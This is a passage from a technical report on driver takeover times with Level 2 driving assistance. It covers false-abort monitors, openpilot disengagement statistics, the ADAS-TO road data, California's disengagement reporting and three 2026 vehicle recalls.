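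The benefit for a steering fault is probably even greater than 0.58 seconds. In the experiments without a request, timing started at a critical event outside the car that an attentive driver could see, such as a stationary vehicle ahead. But a driver can't see that a steering motor is weak until the car has started to drift.

*Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (George, Suryana and colleagues, 2026) examined what happens when the driver intervenes while faulty assistance is still steering. Wearing virtual-reality headsets, 24 participants overtook slower traffic at 50 km/h on a two-lane road. In each of eight automated trials, the car steered towards a motorcyclist without alerting the driver. In four trials, the driver and the steering motor both turned the wheel throughout. In the other four, the assistance gave up control when the driver applied more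 than 0.2 newton metres of torque, and gradually resumed once the torque had stayed below that level for a second.

Drivers rated the car's understanding of their intentions lower when they and the assistance pulled against each other more. They also commented that resistance to their steering reduced their sense of control. This is a reason for the assistance to yield promptly when a driver corrects it. But the automatic return is risky, because it restores the same faulty steering a second after the driver relaxes. George and colleagues treat their findings as preliminary, since the participants were all aged 23 to 36 and came from one university's community.

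### How widely takeover times vary

Zhang and colleagues collected 520 mean takeover times from 129 studies with 4,556 participants. The means ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds and averaged 2.72 seconds. For Level 2 assistance, the average was 2.14 seconds over 62 experimental conditions. Zhang and colleagues excluded experiments that required drivers to keep a hand on the wheel, so their figures apply best to hands-off assistance. Only five of the studies used a real car.

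The table shows how much the mean changed when researchers varied one factor within a study.

| Change | Effect on mean takeover time |
|---|---|
| Holding a device | +1.33 s |
| More time available before the hazard | +1.35 s |
| Eyes closed, compared with alert and no task | +1.19 s |
| Visual task on a hands-free device | +0.29 s |
| Sound or vibration instead of a visual request alone | −1.41 s |
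| Second takeover instead of the first | −1.00 s |

The figures for closed eyes and for sound or vibration each come from five or fewer studies. The large gap between handheld and hands-free tasks suggests that much of the delay comes from putting the device down and moving the arms back to the wheel.

Zhang and colleagues also fitted a model that combines these influences. It predicts that a Level 2 driver who is looking at a handheld device takes about 2.5 seconds on average to respond to an urgent request without sound or vibration. Chen and colleagues used the same figure as the standard reaction time in their openpilot simulations, so their simulated driver represents an average distracted driver rather than a slow one.

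A designer who sets the threshold from a mean ignores the slow drivers, who are the most likely to crash. The size of this error can be estimated from a correction in the same meta-analysis. Some studies reported only medians, and Zhang and colleagues multiplied these by 1.123 to estimate the means. If individual takeover times follow a log-normal distribution, a skewed curve with a long tail of slow responses, this ratio also determines their spread σ on a logarithmic scale:

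mean/median = exp(σ²/2) = 1.123, so σ ≈ 0.48.

With the Level 2 mean of 2.14 seconds, half of takeovers would then start within 1.9 seconds, but 5% would start after 4.2 seconds and 1% after 5.8 seconds.

On the straight road described earlier, a prompt, immediate disengagement left the driver almost five seconds before the car reached the lane line. That is more than twice the mean takeover time, yet about 3% of drivers would respond too late. This 3% is about three times the crash rate at which false aborts cancelled out the monitor's benefit in the earlier cost example, although not every lane departure ends in a crash. In the motorway bend, where the car reached the line after about one second, roughly nine in ten drivers would respond too late.

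Very slow responses may be more common than this curve predicts. In a Level 3 experiment, *Analysing the effect of gender on the human–machine interaction* recorded about 300 takeovers with a mean of 3.98 seconds, a standard deviation of 1.85 and a maximum of 16.30. A log-normal curve with that mean and standard deviation would produce a response that slow only about once in 3,000 takeovers. One extreme value is weak evidence, but the published averages are probably also too low, because they leave out drivers who never responded. Zhang and colleagues warn that their data cannot establish a safe time budget or the likelihood of a crash.

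*Take-over time in highly automated vehicles* (Eriksson and Stanton, 2017) reports the widest range of takeover times, from 1.9 to 25.7 seconds. In the study, 26 drivers resumed control in non-critical situations while they either monitored the system or read a newspaper, and reading made their times longer and more variable. The range shows how long some people take when a request doesn't seem urgent. It doesn't mean that someone would need 25 seconds in an emergency, since Zhang and colleagues found that drivers take over faster when a request is urgent. According to the University of Southampton's *'Takeover time' in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017), the researchers want designers to consider the whole range of times as well as the average.

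A driver may not yet have control of the car after making a first input. *Examining the Effects of Visibility and Time Headway on the Takeover Risk* measures the time to each step in 540 takeovers from automation that allows the driver to look away. On average, drivers pressed the takeover button after 3.12 seconds and needed another 3.89 seconds to regain control. The slowest took 21.20 seconds to regain control after pressing the button.

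### Immediate and staged requests

A staged request, like a soft disengagement, begins with a warning, and drivers use up part of the extra time it gives them. In a review of earlier experiments, Eriksson and Stanton found mean takeover times of 1.14, 2.05, 2.69 and 3.04 seconds for time budgets of 3, 4, 6 and 7 seconds. Drivers given 7 seconds took 1.9 seconds longer than those given 3, so just over half of the additional four seconds remained as a safety margin.

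The extra time can also change what drivers do first. *How Does Approaching a Lead Vehicle and Monitoring Request Affect Drivers' Takeover Performance?* describes a simulated driving experiment in which some takeover requests followed an earlier request to watch the road. Between 17.9% and 25.6% of participants took over before looking back at the road when there was no earlier request, compared with fewer than 2.6% when there was one. Drivers who take over before looking have short recorded takeover times, but for a moment neither they nor the car is monitoring the traffic. An immediate disengagement could provoke the same reaction in a driver who is looking at a phone.

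*Optimal Time Intervals in Two-Stage Takeover Warning Systems* compares gaps of 3, 5, 7 and 9 seconds between the two warning stages. Drivers took over faster with gaps of 5 or 7 seconds than with 3 or 9, although those who scored high for neuroticism showed no significant difference. openpilot's soft disengagement lasts three seconds, so a longer countdown might help some drivers when the assistance can still steer properly.

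Production cars may leave far less time. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* (2025) tested two cars in situations beyond the limits of their steering assistance. One issued its takeover request 0.56 seconds before leaving the lane, and the other 0.47 seconds before. Both intervals are shorter than the shortest of the 520 mean takeover times that Zhang and colleagues collected. A driver who waits for such a late request is in almost as much danger as one who gets no request.

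### Unnecessary requests and trust

A false abort could speed up the driver's next takeover by giving them practice. Zhang and colleagues found that people took over about one second faster on their second attempt. But a false abort could also slow the next response if the driver learns that requests are rarely necessary and stops taking them seriously, which psychologists call the cry-wolf effect.

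In Blanco and colleagues' test-track experiment, after 18 requests without a hazard, drivers responded to the alert for a real lane drift as quickly as they had to earlier requests of the same kind. They also reported high trust in the assistance before, during and after the drive. The car had made about 12 unnecessary requests an hour, slightly above the target of ten false alarms an hour for Kang and Seo's robot.

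This is a weak test of the cry-wolf effect. Taking over when asked was part of the participants' job, so they had little reason to ignore a request. The genuine request came as the drift began, and most drivers reacted before the car had moved noticeably, so it seemed to them much like the previous 18 requests. Every driver had also received those earlier requests, so improvement from practice could have hidden a loss of trust.

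Experiments with other designs could give the opposite result. Repeated requests mostly give drivers practice if they are told to obey every one, but drivers who may ignore requests, and lose nothing by ignoring false ones, learn to wait. To separate the two effects, researchers could vary the share of false requests between groups, let drivers choose whether to respond, and then introduce one real fault. They would also need a group with no earlier requests.

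Waiting to respond is a greater danger with a soft disengagement than with an immediate one, because a driver who expects another false alarm can wait to see whether the alarm clears, and will sometimes be right to do so. After an immediate disengagement, the car has already stopped steering, whether or not the driver believes the alarm.

False aborts may also affect how people use the assistance, though the evidence is indirect. *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged*, from the American insurance industry's road-safety institute (IIHS), reports Alexandra Mueller's survey of 1,260 owners, some of whose cars stop lane centring whenever the driver steers. Mueller suggests that this may discourage drivers from intervening, because repeatedly switching the system back on is a nuisance. False aborts cause the same nuisance. Romano notes in *Impact of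 lane keeping assist system camera misalignment on driver behavior* that drivers have shown little interest in lane-keeping assistance, and links a similar finding to nuisance and false alarms, but assumes this link rather than measuring it.

### Drivers who expect a failure

Drivers in laboratory experiments experience far more failures than a driver on the road would. George and colleagues included a failure in every automated trial and told participants beforehand that the system might cause collisions. The University of Southampton reports that requests came every 30 to 45 seconds in Eriksson and Stanton's experiment. Of the 129 studies in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, 92 tested the same people under several conditions. Under the example budget used earlier, a driver would experience a false abort about once every three years.

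That driver would probably respond more slowly than the participants did. Zhang and colleagues found that people who could anticipate a request took over about half a second faster. Attention also declines with use, according to IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation*. Suppose drivers take one second longer than the Level 2 average to respond to their first abort after months of trouble-free use, with the same relative spread. The share who respond too late on the straight road would then rise from about 3% to 13%. The added second is a guess. It may be too high, because the average already includes some first takeovers, or too low, because it doesn't account for the decline in attention.

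Some of the bias may be in the opposite direction. Zhang and colleagues suggest that participants may hurry less because a simulator poses no physical danger. Simulator studies also usually measure from an explicit request, whereas drivers on the road may start to intervene before the assistance disengages (Wang and Zhou, 2026, *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*).

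Bends are a more serious gap in the evidence, because drivers have the least time there. *Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2025) describes an experiment in which each participant took over nine times, always on straight stretches of a simulated motorway to reduce simulator sickness. Zhang and colleagues grouped takeovers on curved roads with other situations that call for braking or steering, such as roadworks, so the effect of a bend cannot be isolated from their averages.

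## Records from road use: disengagements, false interventions and failures

Recordings of everyday driving avoid one of the main biases of laboratory experiments, because nobody warns drivers on the road that a failure is coming. But drivers often disengage the assistance for their own reasons, which makes a monitor's aborts hard to find in the records.

### Who ends the assistance

Wang and Zhou's ADAS-TO dataset contains 16,446 takeovers by 364 drivers in 99 vehicle models. Each clip lasts 20 seconds, with the disengagement in the middle, and combines video of the road with the car's speed, steering, pedal and assistance signals. The recording devices all ran software based on openpilot, but in about two-thirds of the clips the car's factory system was driving and the device only logged data.

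In 60% of the clips, the driver was turning, changing lanes or stopping at a light or sign. After reviewing the videos, Wang and Zhou kept 6,206 takeovers in which the car stayed in its lane or continued behind another vehicle. When the team relabelled 325 clips without seeing the original labels, the new labels matched the originals for 79.4% of them.

Even in the remaining takeovers, the driver usually acted first. In 65.6% of those that involved braking or steering, the driver began to brake or steer while the assistance was still on. This input came a median of only 0.08 seconds before the assistance turned off, which suggests that it often caused the disengagement. Some of the other 34.4% may also have been driver disengagements, because a driver can press the cancel button and then brake.

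A smaller sample of 308 disengagements, all while the car was closing on the vehicle ahead, gives a better idea of how rare system aborts may be. Of these, 209 began with the driver braking. In 12 cases (3.9%), the signals showed no driver input from ten seconds before the disengagement to two seconds after it. These could be system aborts, but some may be presses of the cancel button. In another 54, the driver's only input came more than two seconds before the disengagement, so the cause is unclear.

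ADAS-TO therefore contains little information about how production systems abort. It also can't be used to calculate an hourly rate, because that would require continuous recordings, including the hours when nobody took over.

### The gap to the vehicle ahead after a takeover

In 2,031 of the takeovers, the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead when the assistance disengaged. In 78.5% of these, the minimum time to collision was lower in the five seconds after disengagement than in the five seconds before. When drivers braked, the average time to collision reached its lowest point about 1.2 seconds after disengagement.

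A minimum time to collision that comes after the disengagement doesn't mean that disengaging made the situation more dangerous. If both vehicles hold their speeds, the time to collision falls by one second every second. With a gap s and a closing speed c, it starts to rise only when the car's deceleration exceeds that of the vehicle ahead by more than c²/s. At a closing speed of 5 m/s and a gap of 30 metres, that is 0.83 m/s². If pressing the brake disengages the assistance at once and the car takes another half second to reach that deceleration, the minimum will usually come after the disengagement, even if the takeover is safe.

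The delay still matters for a monitor's threshold. A threshold that leaves the driver only enough time to touch the brake is too high, because the car then needs time to slow down.

Wang and Zhou also reviewed 749 takeovers selected for small safety margins, unusual vehicle motion or a strong driver response. In 97 of them, the vehicle ahead was visible in the video, but in the logged data it was missing, appeared late or didn't match the video. A monitor that compares the predicted and observed positions of tracked vehicles can't register a mismatch for a vehicle that isn't tracked. In the 97 cases, assistance may have stayed on despite a perception error until the driver intervened. However, the logs don't include the factory systems' internal choice of target, so those systems may have detected vehicles that are missing from the logs.

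### Excess looming

Wang and Zhou also tested whether the way the assistance was driving could predict a takeover. They measured looming, Λ = c/s, which is the closing speed divided by the gap, or the inverse of the time to collision. They then fitted a standard car-following model to 822 cases in which the driver followed the same vehicle for at least five seconds after taking over. In the fitted model, a driver's deceleration in m/s² is

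a = 3.21 × v^0.74 × s^(−0.22) × Λ,

where v is the car's speed in metres per second and s is the gap in metres. The model applies a delay of 0.34 seconds to the gap and the looming, and a further lag for the car's response.

The method assesses the assistance at a given moment by simulating how the fitted driver would have driven behind the same vehicle, starting one second earlier. Excess looming is the observed looming minus the simulated looming, or zero if the difference is negative.

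Suppose a car travelling at 25 m/s is 60 metres behind a slower vehicle and closing at 4 m/s. If the assistance doesn't brake, the gap is 56 metres a second later and the looming is 4/56 = 0.071 per second. The fitted driver would have cut the closing speed to about 3.3 m/s, which gives a looming of 0.059 per second, so the excess is 0.012 per second.

Each additional 0.01 per second of excess looming raised the odds of disengagement in the next quarter-second by about 20%, after controlling for speed, closing speed and looming itself. In the example, the odds would rise by about 25%.

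But adding excess looming barely improved Wang and Zhou's predictions, raising the AUROC from 0.756 to 0.765. The AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen interval ending in disengagement gets a higher score than a randomly chosen one that doesn't, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The gain was probably small because the car's current motion already contains most of the same information.

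The model may also make the assistance look worse than it is. It describes drivers who had just taken over, often because they were getting too close, and who may have braked harder than usual. That caution could account for some of the excess.

The method does not accumulate excess looming, a form of mismatch, because each simulation restarts from the car's actual state one second earlier. A CUSUM could add up the excess over a longer approach, but it would need an allowance because the excess was above zero in 79% of the intervals studied.

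### False alarms per interval, per approach and per hour

Wang and Zhou tested their prediction model as an alarm on 308 approaches that ended in disengagement within three seconds and 1,268 comparison approaches that did not. The model produced a score every quarter-second. At one threshold, the alarm caught 57.1% of the disengagements and went off falsely in 5.3% of the intervals in the comparison approaches.

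A three-second approach contains 12 intervals, and a single high score triggers the alarm. As a result, 10.0% of the comparison approaches contained a false alarm. If the intervals had been independent, 48% of full-length approaches would have contained one. The actual share was lower mainly because high scores tend to come in runs.

When Wang and Zhou set the threshold by the highest score in each approach instead, the results were as follows.

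| Comparison approaches with a false alarm | Disengagements caught | Caught at least 1 s early |
|---|---|---|
| 2.3% | 33.1% | 19.8% |
| 5.3% | 48.0% | 29.2% |
| 11.6% | 57.8% | 38.3% |

An alarm with a false-alarm rate of 5.3% can therefore catch 57.1% or 48.0% of disengagements, depending on whether the rate is calculated over intervals or approaches.

Neither rate gives the number of alarms per hour, which also depends on how often the car closes on another vehicle. At 20 such approaches an hour, a 5.3% false alarm rate would produce about one false alarm an hour. Even the strictest setting in the table would produce one about every two hours, roughly 460 times the earlier example budget of one per 1,000 hours. The true rate could be higher, because the comparison approaches came from calm stretches with no driver input for ten seconds and no disengagement within a minute.

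As in the Autopilot study, takeovers are also an imperfect measure of danger, so some of the false alarms may have been correct warnings.

### How often openpilot disengages by itself

comma.ai has counted system-initiated disengagements directly. In *A 2020 Theme* (2020), the company set a goal of 1,000 hours between failures for openpilot 1.0 and expected to reach it that year. In 2022, it published counts from customers' cars for four successive releases. It treats immediate disengagements caused by the system as unplanned, and counts system-triggered soft-disengagement events separately. The rates below are calculated from its event counts.

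| Release | Hours engaged | Unplanned disengagements | Hours between them | Hours between soft-disengagement events |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8.12 | 40,189 | 526 | 76 | 37 |
| 0.8.13 | 21,832 | 195 | 112 | 19 |
| 0.8.14 | 11,557 | 35 | 330 | 32 |
| 0.8.15 | 9,975 | 18 | 554 | 19 |

For soft-disengagement events in 0.8.13 and 0.8.14, comma.ai gives averages of 32 and 39 hours, both longer than its own event counts imply.

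The average time between unplanned disengagements rose sevenfold but reached just over half the goal. comma.ai noted that each type of event in 0.8.15 occurred less than once per 1,000 hours, but a driver is exposed to all of them. If the 18 events were independent, the 90% confidence interval for the overall average is about 370 to 860 hours, so the shortfall is probably not due to chance.

Part of the improvement may also come from a change in what comma.ai counted. From the 0.8.13 report onwards, it left out failures caused by known bugs in the cars' control units. Excluding them makes sense for measuring comma.ai's own software, but drivers still lose assistance when these failures occur.

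openpilot's engagement counter raises an event when openpilot is engaged without the panda's permission, and many of the unplanned disengagements came from this event. There were 152 in release 0.8.12 and another 152 in 0.8.13, in about half as many hours. comma.ai blamed the higher rate mostly on a bug in the panda's code for Nissan cars, which withdrew permission whenever the panda blocked a message. The alarm was correct because openpilot had lost control of the car, although nothing in the car was broken. By release 0.8.15, the count had fallen to five, on two devices.

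The best road evidence about accumulated mismatch comes from openpilot's soft-disengagement check on its running estimates of how the car steers. In release 0.8.12, this check triggered 687 times, or once every 58 hours. In nearly 90% of cases, the estimate of the steering ratio or tyre stiffness was out of range. After release 0.8.13 improved the estimator, as described earlier, the check triggered only 14 times in 21,832 hours, or once every 1,560 hours. This drop suggests that most of the earlier alarms were probably false.

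Two releases later, the count jumped to 191, but all of the events came from eight devices, about 24 each. Those cars may have had real steering problems, or openpilot's equations may have described them poorly, and the counts can't distinguish the two. The average of one event every 52 hours is also misleading, because most drivers never saw the alert and a few saw it repeatedly. Similarly, a fleet could stay within a limit on the average number of false aborts even if a few cars had many.

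comma.ai reported that most soft-disengagement events in release 0.8.12 ended without stopping the assistance. The same report included 50 alarms from a detector meant to notice when the device was falling. Most were false, so comma.ai switched the detector off until it could be improved.

*openpilot 0.9.0*, comma.ai's post on its November 2022 release, has no such count. *Refactoring for Growth* reports that by release 0.9.7 openpilot was engaged for 54% of miles and 29% of driving time, but these figures measure use rather than reliability. In the 0.8.15 data, openpilot was already engaged for 32% of the time.

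The counts don't include driving mistakes that the driver corrects. In *A 2020 Theme*, comma.ai set a separate goal of 100 miles between mistakes, or about one every hour and a half at 108 km/h. Even if openpilot met both goals, drivers would have to correct roughly 670 mistakes without help from a monitor for every unplanned disengagement.

### Why California's reports answer a different question

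Since 2014, California has required companies testing self-driving cars to report disengagements every year. California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test* (2026) explains that a disengagement in these reports means a safety driver took control because of a technology failure or another concern. The latest reports cover more than 9 million miles between December 2024 and November 2025.

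These reports cover only automation at Level 3 and above, so they exclude Level 2 assistance. Their counts also depend on how test drivers behave. A cautious company may tell its drivers to intervene early, which produces more disengagements even if its software is better. California DMV warns that the reports aren't designed for comparing companies. *A 2020 Theme* gives another reason not to compare openpilot's mistakes with these figures, since openpilot tries to work wherever the driver switches it on, while driverless test cars stay in areas mapped in advance.

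The state has since decided to stop collecting disengagement reports. California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* says the reports included precautionary and routine interventions and "did not provide meaningful safety insights". The DMV's *Statement of Reasons for the Modified Regulatory Text* also cites the overreporting of routine deactivations. Under the replacement rule, companies must report a test driver's takeover only if it follows a malfunction or degradation that prevents the system from driving reliably. The state approved the new regulations on 28 April 2026, according to the DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026).

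The same narrower definition would be useful for Level 2, where routine takeovers are even more common. But it would still miss false aborts, in which the driver has to take over although the driving system has not malfunctioned. A useful record would need the reason for each abort, whether an inspection found a fault, and the hours driven.

California also proposed that companies report hard braking during tests on roads with a speed limit of 35 mph or higher. The proposal defined hard braking as deceleration above 5 m/s² that lasts at least half a second and reduces speed by at least 3 m/s. Like an accumulator, this rule depends on both size and duration. The reports would cover many cases of strong false braking, but not a car that stops steering in a bend.

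### Three recalls

Three recalls in the United States in 2026 covered privately owned cars whose driver assistance could cut out, intervene falsely or stay on when it should stop. None of the published descriptions shows that accumulated prediction error was involved.

Ford recalled 254,640 SUVs because their image-processing software could reset unexpectedly. Fox Business' *Ford recalls more than 254,000 SUVs due to software issues* reports that a reset could disable the rear-view camera image, lane-keeping assist, pre-collision assist and blind-spot monitoring. According to Car Dealership Guy's *Ford recalls 250,000 SUVs as mounting callbacks raise dealer concerns* (2026), the American road-safety regulator NHTSA announced the recall on 24 March, and Ford could install the fix at a dealer or over the air.

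The descriptions give the reset as the cause but don't explain what triggered it. The recall is an example of a common-cause failure, since one reset could disable both lane-keeping assist and pre-collision assist. If a monitor that accumulates prediction error ran in the same software, a reset could also clear its total. A separate processor that checks for missing messages would be better suited to detecting this fault than a monitor that compares predicted and measured motion. Losing lane-keeping assist is less abrupt than losing lane centring in a bend, because lane-keeping assist generally acts only when the car drifts towards a line.

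Hyundai's recall, number 26V316, concerns a false intervention. According to Consumer Reports, software in the front cameras of certain 2025 and 2026 Tucson SUVs and Santa Cruz pickups could make the collision-avoidance system brake too early and unexpectedly. Reports to the company or regulators included four crashes in which another vehicle hit a Hyundai from behind, and four injuries. The remedy is a software update.

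These were unwanted activations of the brakes, not disengagements, and the published description doesn't explain the error in the camera software. They are still strong evidence that a false alarm can injure people when it makes the car act. Requiring the danger signal to persist for longer could prevent some false braking, but at a closing speed of 10 m/s, the gap shrinks by a metre with each additional tenth of a second. How often the system braked falsely can't be calculated from the four crashes without the number of activations and the hours driven.

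The third recall, described in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26V377* (2026), covers 1,013 Lincoln Nautilus SUVs from the 2019 model year. Their lane-centring system may not adequately detect that the driver has let go of the wheel, so it could keep steering without the driver's hands on it. Ford had issued a software fix in a 2019 recall, but its records wrongly listed these vehicles as repaired, so the fault could have remained for about seven years.

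This recall involves a check on the driver, not on whether the car moves as predicted. Such systems commonly warn drivers whose hands have been off the wheel for a set time. If the sensor wrongly registers hands on the wheel, the timer never starts, and changing the time limit would make no difference. The repair records were also a problem, because anyone relying on them would have had no reason to inspect the vehicles again.
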